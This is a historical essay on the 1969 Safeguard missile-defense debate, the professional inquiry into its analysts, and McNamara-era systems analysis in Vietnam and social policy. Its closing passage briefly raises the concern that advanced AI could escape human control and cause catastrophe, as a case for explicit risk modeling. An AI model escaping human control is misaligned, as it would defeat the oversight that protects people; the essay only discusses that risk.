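By the mid-1960s Robert McNamara had concluded that the United States would probably lose a race between its missile defenses and Soviet missiles. In January 1967 President Johnson asked every past and present presidential science adviser and director of Pentagon research whether a nationwide defense against a Soviet attack would work. They all said no, according to *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?* (Doty, 1972). That September McNamara nevertheless announced Sentinel, a light defense against a hypothetical Chinese attack. Protests followed when the Army began acquiring land for missile sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities.

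On March 14, 1969, President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard. Safeguard used essentially the same radars and interceptors, but its main purpose was to protect the Air Force's 1,000 Minuteman intercontinental missiles in their underground silos. In August the Senate backed it by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

A defense of cities has to stop almost every warhead, but a defense of silos succeeds if enough missiles survive to retaliate. Protecting silos also fitted Wohlstetter's argument that planners should judge a nuclear force by what would survive an attack. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Operations Research Society of America (ORSA) Goes Political* (1971), opponents of Safeguard called the change of purpose a response to a political problem. Whatever its motive, the administration now had to show that Minuteman would become vulnerable and that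 Safeguard could protect it.

The vote was about more than these two claims. Senator Edmund Muskie, for example, argued in *Safeguard and National Priorities*, in the Congressional Record, that it concerned national priorities as well as security. But the case for starting Safeguard at once depended on a forecast of how many Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in the mid-1970s.

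### A quarter or one in twenty

The forecast began with the SS-9, a large Soviet missile. The Soviet Union had more than 200 in 1969, and the administration suggested that it might build 50 a year and arm each with three five-megaton warheads aimed at different targets. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, assumed 500 missiles and 1,500 warheads by 1975. He said that possibly "fewer than 100" of more than 1,000 American missiles would survive an attack, according to The Press' *Effect Of Nuclear Attack Estimated* (1969).

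George Rathjens of MIT, who had directed weapons evaluation at a research institute that advised the Pentagon, was more optimistic. In a letter that the Federation of American Scientists reprinted, he estimated that at least 25 percent of the missiles would survive, and he put the estimate of Wohlstetter and the Pentagon's spokesmen at 5 percent. Doty reports the same two figures. For a force of 1,000 missiles, they mean at least 250 survivors and 50, respectively.

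A simple illustration shows how little the two men had to disagree to get such different results. Suppose the Soviet Union aims two warheads at each silo, and each has an independent probability p of destroying it:

share of silos surviving = (1 − p)²

A quarter of the silos survive if p is 0.5, and 5 percent survive if p is about 0.78. Both values would have been believable for a weapon that did not yet exist.

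The probability p depends on how reliable and accurate the missile is, how powerful its warhead is and how much blast the silo can withstand. Rathjens used one-megaton warheads. Wohlstetter used five-megaton warheads, each with a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo, and assumed that the Soviet Union could replace most of the missiles that failed. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who opposed Safeguard, told the Senate that the calculations also differed in warhead accuracy and silo hardness.

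The next table illustrates how much each of these inputs matters, but does not reproduce either man's calculation. It assumes 500 SS-9s, 1,000 silos and an invented failure rate of 20 percent. In the starting case, each missile carries three five-megaton warheads, and each warhead that arrives has a 95 percent chance of destroying its silo. The other figures come from the hit-probability formula used earlier for shelters, with the lethal distance growing as the cube root of the warhead's power and shrinking as the cube root of the silo's hardness.

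| Assumption | Silos surviving |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union replaces every missile that fails | 4% |
| It replaces 85% of them | 7% |
| It replaces none | 15% |
| It replaces none, and the silos are twice as hard | 21% |
| It replaces none, and the CEP is a third larger | 23% |
| It replaces none, and each missile carries four one-megaton warheads | 24% |

Replacing failures helps the attacker because it leaves fewer silos untouched. In the example, 300 of the 1,500 warheads fail. If the attacker can send spares in their place, at least one working warhead reaches every silo. Without replacement, many silos are not hit because the only warhead aimed at them was on a missile that failed. If failures are not replaced, one further change in silo hardness, warhead accuracy or warhead size is enough to bring the result close to Rathjens's figure.

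Two defenders of Wohlstetter, Amoretta Hoeber and David McGarvey, denied that replacement was the main difference. Their letter appears in *Reactions to the Guidelines for the Practice of Operations Research* (1972), a collection of responses to the later inquiry. They pointed out that early in the debate Wohlstetter had used intelligence estimates of how many one-megaton warheads an SS-9 could carry, and had obtained almost the same result without replacement. The arithmetic supports them. If each missile in the illustration carried eight one-megaton warheads instead of four, only 6 percent of the silos would survive. But this calculation depends on a guess about Soviet warheads instead of a guess about Soviet launch procedures.

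### Tactics nobody had tried

Wohlstetter told the Senate that there were "very familiar, well-known methods" of reprogramming missiles to take over the targets of those that failed. Rathjens said he knew of no reason to believe that the Soviet Union used such a technique, and did not think the United States did either. Both statements could be true, because engineers may know a method that neither country has adopted.

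Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for more than a decade, thought reprogramming was possible in principle but very difficult. The Soviet Union would have to detect each failure, choose a spare missile and give it a new target and flight path, all within seconds. The Pentagon had considered such a system for Minuteman and rejected it. Garwin said that if he were planning the Soviet attack, he would aim two warheads at every silo instead. Doty added that the Soviet Union could not rely on reprogramming without first testing it extensively by firing many missiles together.

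These are good reasons to doubt that a Soviet leader would have risked his country on the technique, but they are weaker grounds for an American planner to ignore it, since he might reasonably want protection against a tactic that was merely possible. Wohlstetter and Blackett had disagreed in the same way about Soviet capabilities and intentions.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the Soviet Union could destroy American bombers and Minuteman missiles in one attack. Missiles from submarines near the coast would reach the bomber bases well before missiles from Soviet territory could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched them all together, the explosions at the bomber bases would warn the Minuteman crews in time to fire. If it delayed the submarine launches so that all the missiles landed together, the earlier launches from Soviet territory would warn the bomber crews. To avoid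 both problems, the Soviet Union would have to explode other submarine missiles above the silos to keep the Minuteman missiles from launching, a tactic known as pin-down.

Panofsky argued that a pin-down attack would require an enormous increase in Soviet missiles and greater reliability than the United States itself could achieve. Garwin thought a single submarine out of position could ruin the attack. Hoeber and McGarvey replied, sensibly, that American commanders would not know where the resulting gaps were. They said their own calculations showed that pin-down deserved serious concern, but their letter gave no figures that a reader could check.

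### A defense for a narrow range of threats

Rathjens told the Senate that Minuteman would become vulnerable at some point in the 1970s, and that Safeguard would then do very little to help. He and the other opponents mainly argued that the system would be unnecessary against a small Soviet force and that a large one would overwhelm it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose every warhead that gets through destroys one of the 1,000 silos, the United States needs 300 missiles to survive, and Safeguard can stop 100 warheads. If the Soviet Union attacks with fewer than 700 warheads, enough missiles survive without any defense. If it attacks with more than 800, too few survive even with Safeguard. Safeguard therefore changes the outcome only if the attack has between 700 and 800 warheads. The Soviet Union could cross that range by adding 34 SS-9s with three warheads each, which would take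 about eight months at 50 missiles a year.

A planner who valued every extra surviving missile would see some benefit outside this range, but the Soviet Union could cancel it with another 100 warheads. The Soviets could also attack the radars. Garwin noted that only two of them would defend Minuteman missiles, and that Safeguard could not protect the silos without them.

Hoeber and McGarvey objected that it was unfair to compare a fixed defense with a growing attack, because the United States could expand Safeguard too. They also accused Safeguard's opponents of changing their assumptions, treating Soviet missiles as crude when arguing that Minuteman was safe and as very advanced when arguing that Safeguard would fail. The second charge is only partly fair, because the opponents could consistently argue that Safeguard was unnecessary if Soviet missiles were crude and inadequate if they were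 advanced.

The possibility of expansion was a better argument, but it depended on whether the United States could add defenses more cheaply than the Soviet Union could add warheads, the same question Kent's team had asked about defending cities. Safeguard was badly suited to such a race because its radars were large and expensive. Within a year the Pentagon largely conceded the opponents' point. The secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, admitted that the threat might turn out to be "considerably larger than the Safeguard defense is designed to handle", and the Pentagon decided to develop a smaller, cheaper radar.

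### The society's inquiry

On November 8, 1969, three months after the vote, Wohlstetter asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine his opponents' professional conduct. He was a member of the society, but they were not. The council appointed a committee of six and invited Rathjens and two of his MIT colleagues, the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg, to take part. All three refused. In May 1971, eight of the society's thirteen officers and council members voted to publish the committee's report, which filled the September issue of its journal.

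The report began with about ten pages of general guidelines. A 63-page appendix then examined selected calculations from the debate, mainly those about whether Minuteman and the bombers were vulnerable. The committee did not try to determine whether Safeguard would work.

The committee severely criticized the opponents. It found Rathjens guilty of "specific abuses of professional standards" and faulted Wiesner and Weinberg for having "ascribed official validity" to calculations, according to a summary in *The ABM Issue and the Security of the Nation*, from the Congressional Record. It also criticized the physicist Ralph Lapp and, more mildly, Panofsky. It praised Wohlstetter's work and found a few misstatements by officials who supported Safeguard.

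Some of the criticisms were about real errors. For example, Rathjens, Wiesner and Weinberg had charged the cost of all twelve Safeguard sites to the defense of Minuteman, although the full system had other purposes. This made protecting each missile look more expensive than it was.

Under the guidelines, analysts were to test how sensitive their results were to their assumptions and let their opponents see the analysis. Even Douglas Brooks, a member who wanted no association with the appendix, found the guidelines thoughtful and sound. Wagner (1972), in *Commentary on ORSA Guidelines*, was also impressed. Peters, Nelson and colleagues (1972), in *Reflections on the ORSA Guidelines*, disliked the language enough to answer with a story and a poem.

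Doty thought the committee had not followed its own advice. It discussed at length how many silos would survive an attack by about 500 SS-9s, but did not point out that this number fell in the narrow range where the case for Safeguard was strongest. Varying the number of missiles in the calculation would have revealed more about Safeguard's value than checking Rathjens's arithmetic again.

The committee also proposed that in future debates, supporters of a defense should have to show that it would be desirable in one reasonable set of future circumstances, and opponents that it would be undesirable in every such set. Almost any weapon would pass this test. Garwin compared the decision to buying car insurance, which is worth having if there is an accident but may still cost too much for the risk. R. Stanley La Vallee, who otherwise supported the inquiry, pointed out that under such a rule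 nobody could object to a drug that helped one kind of patient.

### Who should judge an analyst?

Rathjens, Weinberg and Wiesner responded with a 26-page statement. They called the report "the most outrageous performance by an American professional society" they knew of (Eggert, 1971, *ABM Critics Defend Senate Presentation*). Three other prominent scientists, including the former science adviser George Kistiakowsky, complained that the committee had investigated the issues Wohlstetter suggested in a letter, and that the society had cut those suggestions when it published the letter. Howard Berger, a committee member, had been a Pentagon official during the debate. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Rathjens had once removed him from a position of responsibility at another organization.

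The journal's editor, Hugh Miser, replied that the society had sent the three MIT scientists Wohlstetter's complete letter in 1969 and a draft of the report four months before publication. He said they had turned down offers to take part and to publish their comments, and that nobody had shown any of the findings to be wrong. This answered the charge of secrecy well, but findings can all be correct and still mislead if one side in a dispute has chosen what to investigate.

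Other members objected to the society judging individuals at all. The five council members who had voted against publication wrote that the society should not take on a "quasi-judicial function". Garwin compared the inquiry to a court without rules or safeguards, and Saul Gass complained that the committee had written the rules after the players had finished the game. The critics also feared how others would use the report, and their fears were justified. Donald Rumsfeld, then a counselor to President Nixon, told the society's president that the society had performed "a magnificent service" and suggested follow-up work to interest the weekly magazines.

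One supporter of the inquiry, Paul Gottfried, reasonably answered that nobody referees congressional testimony or letters to the *New York Times*, so experts can make claims there that would not survive in a technical journal. If their peers don't check those claims, probably nobody will. But the inquiry's check came two years after the vote, too late to help senators decide.

Doty proposed that congressional committees hire a balanced group of technical consultants who would stay out of the public debate. They would question witnesses during the hearings, require written answers to questions the hearings could not cover, and recommend further sessions if testimony still conflicted. This was a better idea than a later investigation because the consultants could have asked Rathjens and Wohlstetter to run their calculations with each other's inputs before the Senate voted.

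### The assumption both sides shared

Explicit calculation did let the two sides find out exactly where they disagreed. Doty wrote that the calculation required only high school mathematics, and that the same assumptions would have given the same result. Rathjens admitted that he had wrongly accused Wohlstetter of assuming that the Soviet Union could replace all of its failed missiles. Wohlstetter had assumed that it could not replace 15 percent of the failures. In the illustration above, that error changes the share of silos surviving from 7 percent to 4 percent. If the two men had given the Senate only their expert opinions, nobody could have found the mistake or seen how little it mattered.

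Other errors mattered even less. The committee criticized Rathjens for apparently misreading a Pentagon chart, but Howard Margolis, an analyst who had written a long study of the debate, noted that the misreading did not affect the estimate Rathjens gave the Senate.

Philip Morse, who had directed the Navy's operations research in the Second World War and was the society's first president, thought the whole argument missed the point. His wartime group had found that weapons usually performed about three times worse in battle than their designers predicted. If the same were true of an attack predicted to destroy 95 percent of the silos, it would destroy about 32 percent and leave 68 percent. A correction of this size makes the difference between 5 and 25 percent survival look unimportant. Morse concluded that the choice of assumptions was a matter of judgment and "shouldn't be called science".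 He preferred to trust people with long experience of evaluating weapons, although nobody had experienced a nuclear attack on missile silos.

Another reason Brooks thought the difference unimportant was that the United States also had 41 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each. The purpose of protecting Minuteman was to preserve the ability to retaliate, and if the submarines were safe, the country could retaliate whether 50 or 250 Minuteman missiles survived. The committee admitted near the end of its appendix that the public debate had failed to deal with this question, but gave it less than two pages. A better criterion would have been the damage that all the surviving American forces could do, which Pentagon analysts already knew how to estimate.

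The calculations also depended on a forecast of Soviet forces that proved wrong. Panofsky had warned the Senate in 1969 that uncertainty about how many SS-9s would carry multiple warheads mattered far more than the experts' differences. By late 1971 there was still no confirmed Soviet test of independently aimed warheads, and Rathjens said he would now raise his estimate of how many silos would survive. Opponents argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Charges Administration Misrepresents Soviet Threat* (1972) that the administration's own facts showed the threat receding. The Soviet Union eventually deployed only about 300 SS-9s and never gave them independently aimed warheads. With one warhead each and a 20 percent failure rate, they could have destroyed at most 240 silos, leaving at least 76 percent of Minuteman intact.

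The Soviet Union began to deploy other missiles with independently aimed warheads in the mid-1970s. Wohlstetter was therefore right that Minuteman would face a serious threat, but he expected it too early, as RAND had done with the missile threat to SAC. Safeguard did not last long enough to counter that threat. Its only site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, became fully operational on September 28, 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to close it.

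## Vietnam and the revolt against systems analysis

By the time of the Safeguard debate, systems analysis had been official practice at the Pentagon for eight years. Robert McNamara became secretary of defense in 1961 and made Charles Hitch, who had led RAND's economists, his comptroller. Alain Enthoven, who had joined RAND in 1956, ran a small systems analysis staff under Hitch. The staff later became a separate office, and in July 1965 the Senate confirmed Enthoven as the assistant secretary in charge of it, according to Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). The office made enemies in the armed services almost at once. By the late 1960s, critics of the Vietnam War, of social planning and of nuclear strategy were also attacking the method, for largely unrelated reasons.

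### A budget arranged by mission

Before 1961 each service drew up its own budget one year at a time. The Navy listed Polaris submarines with its ships and the Air Force listed Minuteman missiles with its weapons, so nobody had to compare them, although both were meant to retaliate after a Soviet attack. Hitch introduced the planning, programming and budgeting system, which grouped weapons by mission and projected their costs five years ahead. Fay (2016) explains in *Rationalizing McNamara's Legacy* that the budget now started from missions instead of the services' requests, and that the systems analysts compared programs that could do the same job.

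Suppose, using invented figures, another billion dollars spent on submarines would add 60 warheads to the number expected to survive an attack, while another billion spent on missiles in silos would add 40. Moving a billion dollars from silos to submarines would then add about 20 surviving warheads at no extra cost. If the Navy and the Air Force each divided its own budget, neither would consider the trade. The five-year projection also made it harder for a service to win approval for an expensive weapon by asking only for the first small payment.

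The office's calculations were usually simple. Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) quotes the political scientist Clark Murdock, who wrote that the analysts cared more about the consequences of different assumptions than about finding the best solution under one set. Enthoven observed that economists learn the necessary theory as sophomores but do not believe it until they have a PhD. The office owed its influence mainly to McNamara. It drafted the memoranda in which he told the president what forces he wanted and why, so a service that disagreed had to respond to the office's figures.

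### How many nuclear wars had the generals fought?

Opponents called McNamara's young advisers the Whiz Kids. According to American Heritage, the advisers applied statistics to problems that officials had usually settled by intuition, interservice bargaining and congressional politics. The magazine adds that their youth and occasional tactlessness worsened the hostility toward them. When an Air Force general challenged Enthoven's analysis, Enthoven replied, "General, I've fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." George Ball, then an undersecretary of state, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that military leaders despised McNamara as one of the "outsiders" and "amateurs" who interfered in their profession.

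This was a good answer for nuclear war. Officers knew how to fly bombers and maintain missiles, and a competent study had to use that knowledge, but they had no experience of how a nuclear war would go. Much of their thinking was also theory. *Lunar Bases to Linebacker* (Dimmitt, 2020) examines theses and journal articles by Air Force officers from 1960 to 1973 and finds wide disagreement. Some officers expected nuclear superiority to prevent and win wars, others expected new technology to transform warfare, and a third group prepared for limited wars. The first two groups dominated in 1960, and Dimmitt concludes that their views rested on abstract predictions.

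Civilians overruled officers on a question of this kind when McNamara cancelled the B-70, a very fast, high-flying bomber. Fay recounts that its supporters in Congress backed down only after President Kennedy intervened personally. McNamara was probably right. A Soviet missile had already shot down a U-2 spy plane flying at about the B-70's planned altitude, and SAC was teaching the crews of its existing bombers to fly low.

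The officers had a better case when they had direct experience of the job. McNamara insisted that the Air Force and the Navy share one new fighter-bomber, the TFX, and chose General Dynamics' design over Boeing's, which the services favored. The Navy's version was too heavy for aircraft carriers, and its program ended in 1968. Ball still thought that sharing aircraft made sense and that the evidence against it was inconclusive, but conceded that the plane might have had a better chance if service experts had been more involved in designing it. Navy pilots had landed on carriers many thousands of times, and the Pentagon's civilians had much less experience with this subject than the people they overruled.

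### Counting the dead

Vietnam had no front lines whose movement could show who was winning. The American military headquarters in Saigon aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them, and the body count became the best-known measure of progress. Fay quotes the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who found it odd that officials gave so much importance to figures widely known to be inaccurate. Gaddis added that even accurate figures would have revealed nothing about how many losses the Vietnamese communists were willing to accept.

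The body count also gave officers a reason to lie, because a commander whose superiors judged him by the number of enemy dead could improve his record by exaggerating it or by counting dead civilians as soldiers. Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in Vietnam and reported in 1977 that 61 percent thought the body count was often inflated.

Critics blamed systems analysis for all this, but the habit of managing by statistics reached the Pentagon by a different route. During the Second World War, McNamara had belonged to the Army Air Forces' "Stat Control" team, which collected figures from every part of the organization so that top managers could direct it. According to Ball, the team then moved to the Ford Motor Company as a group. Systems analysis compares alternatives, whereas a body count only tracks one activity. McNamara believed in both, so his critics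 understandably did not separate them.

### What the Systems Analysis office found

Fay writes that in 1966 the office officially took charge of evaluating progress in the war. Much of its work that year was closer to bookkeeping. In the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 a*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, Enthoven reports that the Army had proposed many changes to the plan for sending troops. The office began to publish regular studies only in January 1967, when the United States already had nearly 400,000 troops in Vietnam.

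*A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprints every article from the fifty issues of the office's *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*. In May 1967 the analysts asked whether attrition could work if the enemy could decline to fight. They categorized 56 firefights from 1966, using detailed narratives sponsored by the services.

| How the fight began | Number |
|---|---|
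| The enemy attacked American troops as they landed | 7 |
| The enemy attacked a defended American position | 17 |
| The enemy ambushed or surrounded a moving American unit | 13 |
| Americans met a fortified enemy, to their commander's surprise | 7 |
| Americans attacked a fortified position they knew about | 3 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 |
| Both sides were surprised | 4 |

The enemy had the advantage of surprise in the first four rows, which cover 44 of the 56 fights. The analysts concluded that enemy losses in 1966 had depended mostly on the enemy's decision to seek combat. If those losses became too high, the enemy could switch to mortar attacks and small raids, and attrition would fail.

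The sample was small, and writers tend to choose dramatic fights, so the exact percentages mean little. But a separate Army study of other battles found that the enemy had started the fighting in 88 percent of them. A third check, using official reports on 77 American operations, was much weaker than it looked. The analysts found that 62 percent of the enemy losses they could classify had occurred when the enemy sought contact, but they could classify only 3,215 of 9,458 losses, so the true share could be anywhere from 21 to 87 percent.

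In September 1968 the office used monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968 to test whether the Americans and their allies controlled the pace of the war. If they did, deaths on both sides should have risen and fallen with allied operations. Instead, deaths rose and fell with enemy attacks, which accounted for about 84 percent of the monthly variation in enemy deaths and 87 percent in American deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relationship to either. The analysts also estimated that the enemy had enough men to fight for at least three more years at the loss rates of early 1968.

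This evidence was useful, but weaker than the percentages make it look. The period included the Tet Offensive of early 1968, when attacks and deaths both soared, and a few such months alone can produce a high correlation. Enemy deaths also correlated moderately with the number of days allied battalions spent on operations. The analysts noted that attacks could explain most of the deaths only if the enemy lost an average of 206 men in each large attack and 30 in each small one. To make their explanation work, they had to add that the enemy also decided when to stand and fight during allied operations, which the correlations did not test.

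The Army Staff objected that the comparison was unfair because an allied operation counted once even if it lasted for weeks and included a dozen fights, while every enemy attack counted separately. This was a real flaw in the test. The Army Staff also argued that an army that uses its initiative mainly to avoid battle is not dominating the battlefield. As the office replied, that argument suited a conventional war like the one in Korea, but the enemy in Vietnam could win by outlasting the Americans.

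In the same letter, the Army objected to another article, in which the analysts had judged South Vietnamese units by the number of enemy they killed. The Army said this was "not a true measure" of the units' effectiveness. It was right, and the analysts had made the mistake that critics later accused them of, although they were also among the first officials to argue in detail that killing the enemy would not win the war.

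### Did anyone use the findings?

The office sent about 350 copies of each issue to readers including the White House, the State Department, the CIA and commanders in Vietnam. In a November 1968 survey, 52 of 55 recipients called the report useful. A State Department official wrote that his office had based a note to the secretary of state on an item in the May 1967 issue, which contained the article on attrition. But the report carried a disclaimer on its first page that it did not necessarily represent the views of the secretary of defense, and readers were free to ignore the report.

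The office had more influence on troop numbers. In the spring of 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, asked for up to 200,000 more men. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b* covers the request in detail. Enthoven told McNamara that, even on the most optimistic assumptions, the reinforcements would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week. This was about 400 more than the enemy could replace, so it would take ten years to wipe out the enemy's forces.

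Even that estimate could easily have been too favorable to Westmoreland, because the 400 was a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If the enemy could replace an eighth more men than the analysts thought, or if American units were overstating enemy losses by an eighth, the enemy could hold out indefinitely. Inflated body counts therefore strengthened the office's case against attrition.

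On May 19 McNamara sent President Johnson a memorandum opposing the request, which Vivian (2019) describes as pessimistic about what more troops could achieve. Johnson approved about 55,000 troops. The office probably helped McNamara make his case, but it did not change his mind, because he had lost confidence in the war before the office issued its first report. He expressed serious misgivings in a secret memorandum of October 14, 1966, excerpted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*. He wrote that the enemy had adopted "a strategy of attriting our national will" (*Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*). When the generals asked for another 206,000 men after Tet, Johnson sent only a small fraction, but by then he also had to consider the shock of the offensive and a hostile public.

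Analysis had even less effect on the bombing of North Vietnam. The CIA estimated that in 1966 the United States spent $9.60 to do each dollar's worth of damage. In August 1967 McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that bombing could not stop the flow of men and supplies to the south. The senators wanted more bombing, and the president approved more targets. The Pentagon's historians titled their account "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation", after the subcommittee's chairman. Around the end of the year Enthoven's office finished its own study of the economic effects, which appears in the contents of *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*, and found that North Vietnam had received more in foreign aid than it had lost to the bombs. Clodfelter (1987) later concluded in *Air Power and Limited War* that the campaign had contributed little to Johnson's goals.

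### Too much analysis, or too little?

Enthoven and Smith, in *How much is enough?*, argue that the war suffered from too little analysis. They say that nobody systematically compared different ways of using American forces in Vietnam. They also say that the president and his advisers wanted candid assessments but would not accept the friction with the military that seeking them would have caused.

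They were defending their own office, but the evidence supports much of what they wrote. The analysts started late and had to work from reports that did not show how most enemy losses had happened. By 1967 they had identified a basic flaw in the strategy of attrition. If someone had done the same work in 1965, before the United States sent most of its troops, Johnson would at least have had to decide whether to act on it.

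Their argument is weaker as an explanation of the whole failure. Officials had good analyses of the bombing and continued it anyway, so another study might have made no difference. An economist also could not have calculated how long North Vietnam would keep fighting. In The Atlantic's *Beware the Idolatry of Numbers*, Ben Heineman accepts that the war began with a fear of communist expansion, but argues that faith in numbers helped convince McNamara and Johnson that they could win it. This is probably true of the early years, when the figures that reached them mostly reported activity, such as bombs dropped and enemies killed. Better analysts would have pointed out that those figures measured only effort.

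Not everyone at RAND thought the war taught a clear lesson. In RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), written for a conference that June, a critic of American policy warned that the "lessons" people drew from Vietnam might prove to be its worst disaster.

### Aerospace engineers and the crime rate

By then the method had spread well beyond defense. In August 1965 Johnson ordered federal civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's budgeting system, which required them to state their objectives, compare ways of reaching them and project the costs over several years. California was already trying something similar, hiring aerospace companies, including Lockheed and North American Aviation, to apply systems analysis to crime, waste, transportation and government information, and later to welfare.

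Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, watched these studies at first hand. In *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967), she argued that the method suited radar networks and rockets, whose parts and results engineers could define, but that people disagreed about what a welfare system or a police force was for. The analyst's choice of objective therefore largely determined the answer. Even adding up costs and benefits required someone to decide whose to count.

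For example, suppose a state can spend $10 million on electronic surveillance that prevents 1,000 burglaries or on job training that prevents 700. If the only objective is to prevent crime, the state should choose surveillance. But suppose the cameras watch 200,000 people and each burglary does $10,000 of harm. Preventing the extra 300 burglaries is then worth $3 million, or $15 for each person watched. The state should choose surveillance only if it thinks the loss of privacy does each person less than $15 of harm, and an analyst cannot determine how large that harm is.

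RAND's economists had recommended presenting choices in this way, and Hoos quoted Hitch's admission that RAND had never begun a major study with satisfactory objectives. Her objection therefore allows systems analysis of social problems, but not letting a contractor set the objective, which is close to what California did. Hoos thought officials who could not state their own goals were leaving the choice to people who knew and cared less about them.

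Some of the failures she described were simply bad work. Companies gave titles such as "demography specialist" to staff who had at best an undergraduate minor in the subject, and ignored the experts they had hired as consultants. The studies of waste and transportation went better, because sanitary and highway engineers knew something about those problems. Hoos admitted that the experiment might prove to be a case of "poor workmanship", and she wanted teams from many disciplines to try again.

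She was more pessimistic about the politics. An official who commissioned a study could take credit for it if he liked the results and bury it if he did not. He could also use it to avoid acting, since nobody could accuse him of delay while the experts were at work. The contractor fulfilled its contract by delivering the report, even if nobody could use it, and the customer had no test of a study as simple as checking whether a new aircraft flew.

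The federal experiment also disappointed its supporters. In 1969 Edwin Harper, Fred Kramer and Andrew Rouse examined sixteen agencies and found that most made decisions much as they had before. Many agencies had few trained analysts and had to produce a lot of paperwork about all their programs at once. In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that they no longer had to submit this paperwork. Many of the agencies had never really used the method, so their experience is better evidence that a president cannot create good analysis by decree than that the method fails on social problems.

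### The quarrel over Kahn

Critics of nuclear strategy objected on moral as well as technical grounds. Reviewing Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* for *Scientific American* in 1961, James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder". The magazine declined to publish Kahn's reply, and he used the reply's proposed title, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*, for his next book. Stanley Kubrick drew on Kahn for the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which a general urges the president to choose 20 million American deaths over 150 million. But some supporters of disarmament, including the historian H. Stuart Hughes, praised *On Thermonuclear War* for making people face what a nuclear war would involve.

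Newman's anger was understandable, but it did not answer Kahn's argument that a war with fewer deaths would be better than one with more. Anatol Rapoport and Philip Green made more serious criticisms. Rapoport, who worked on game theory himself, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists had to assume what each side wanted before they could calculate anything, and that this assumption was political. He also doubted that a probability meant anything for an event that had never happened. Green, a political scientist, charged in *Deadly Logic* (1966) that theorists of deterrence claimed scientific authority for conclusions that depended on a hostile view of the Soviet Union and left out moral questions.

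A simple game illustrates the first point. The numbers show how good each result is for the United States, and the Soviet Union ranks its own results the same way.

| | Soviet Union disarms | Soviet Union arms |
|---|---|---|
| United States disarms | 3 | 0 |
| United States arms | 4 | 1 |

The United States does better by arming whether the Soviet Union disarms (4 instead of 3) or arms (1 instead of 0). The Soviet Union reasons the same way, so both arm and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by disarming. Now suppose that each government values mutual disarmament at 5 instead of 3, because it would rather live in peace than dominate the other. If the United States thinks the chance that the Soviet Union will disarm is q, it can expect 5q from disarming and 4q + (1 − q) from arming, so it should disarm if q is more than one half. The strategist has changed only one number, representing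 what the two governments want, and the advice is no longer always to arm.

The Pentagon's analysts made moral assumptions when they chose a criterion for comparing forces. Glenn Kent's team counted American lives saved, while the calculations for assured destruction counted Soviet deaths as a measure of success. A planner who gave some weight to Soviet lives could have ranked the same forces differently, and the calculations did not justify giving those lives no weight.

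The charge that the strategists passed these assumptions off as science is less fair. Kahn listed his optimistic assumptions, and RAND's 1956 report on protecting SAC stated that it was not predicting a Soviet attack. The charge fits McNamara better, because he presented assured destruction as a finding instead of a budget decision. Rapoport and Green also made assumptions. Anyone who expected the Soviet Union to respond to American restraint with restraint was guessing at the value of q, with no better evidence than the strategists had.

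### What Laird changed and what survived

Some in Congress, including Mendel Rivers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, wanted to abolish Enthoven's office. Congress had also never fully accepted the new budget format. Its committees still voted money for categories such as personnel and procurement, so the Pentagon had to convert its mission-based plans back into those categories.

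Melvin Laird, a former congressman who became Nixon's secretary of defense in 1969, kept the systems analysis office but took away much of its power. He gave each service a spending limit and let it propose its own forces within that limit. The analysts reviewed the proposals and no longer drafted the secretary's memoranda to the president. The spending limits corrected a weakness in the old system. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, whom Fay cites, argued that the services had no reason to stop asking for more when their plans ignored how much money was available. But the limits also made it harder to move money between services. In the earlier example, the Navy would have had to find the extra billion dollars for submarines within its own limit, even though the Air Force was getting less for the same money.

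The office kept publishing its Vietnam reports until January 1972. It later became Program Analysis and Evaluation, and in 2009 Congress created the office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which took over its work. The budgeting system also survived, with the word "execution" added to its name. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing it, partly because it was too slow to adapt to new technology.

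Writers still disagree about whether McNamara's changes were an improvement. Fay accepts that economic tools are valuable and credits the Whiz Kids with showing that Soviet conventional forces in Europe were less dominant than people had thought. But he considers defense mainly a political problem, and argues that McNamara made the system less efficient by ignoring this. War on the Rocks' *In Defense of Defense Analysis*, by the RAND analysts John Speed Meyers and Jonathan Wong, points out that Fay also claims nobody can measure the efficiency of a peacetime military, so he cannot know that it fell. They add that McNamara understood politics well enough to use the budget to bring the generals and admirals under civilian control.

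Meyers and Wong are right about the contradiction, but they do not show that efficiency rose. They wonder how much more the services would have duplicated one another's weapons without the system, which nobody can observe. Their claim about civilian control is easier to check. Before 1961, a secretary of defense who doubted a service's request had few numbers except those the service gave him, and afterwards he had a staff that could produce its own figures.

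## How far the nuclear cases support modeling AI catastrophe

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport doubted that a probability meant anything for an event that had never happened. Researchers now have a similar disagreement about advanced AI. Some fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control and do enormous harm, perhaps even causing human extinction, and nobody can estimate that risk by counting past cases. Nobody could estimate the risk of nuclear war that way in 1954 either, but Wohlstetter's team still found that SAC parked its bombers too close together and would take too long to evacuate them, and the Air Force could fix both problems. Explicit models might help people prepare for an AI catastrophe too.

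### Who makes the argument from precedent

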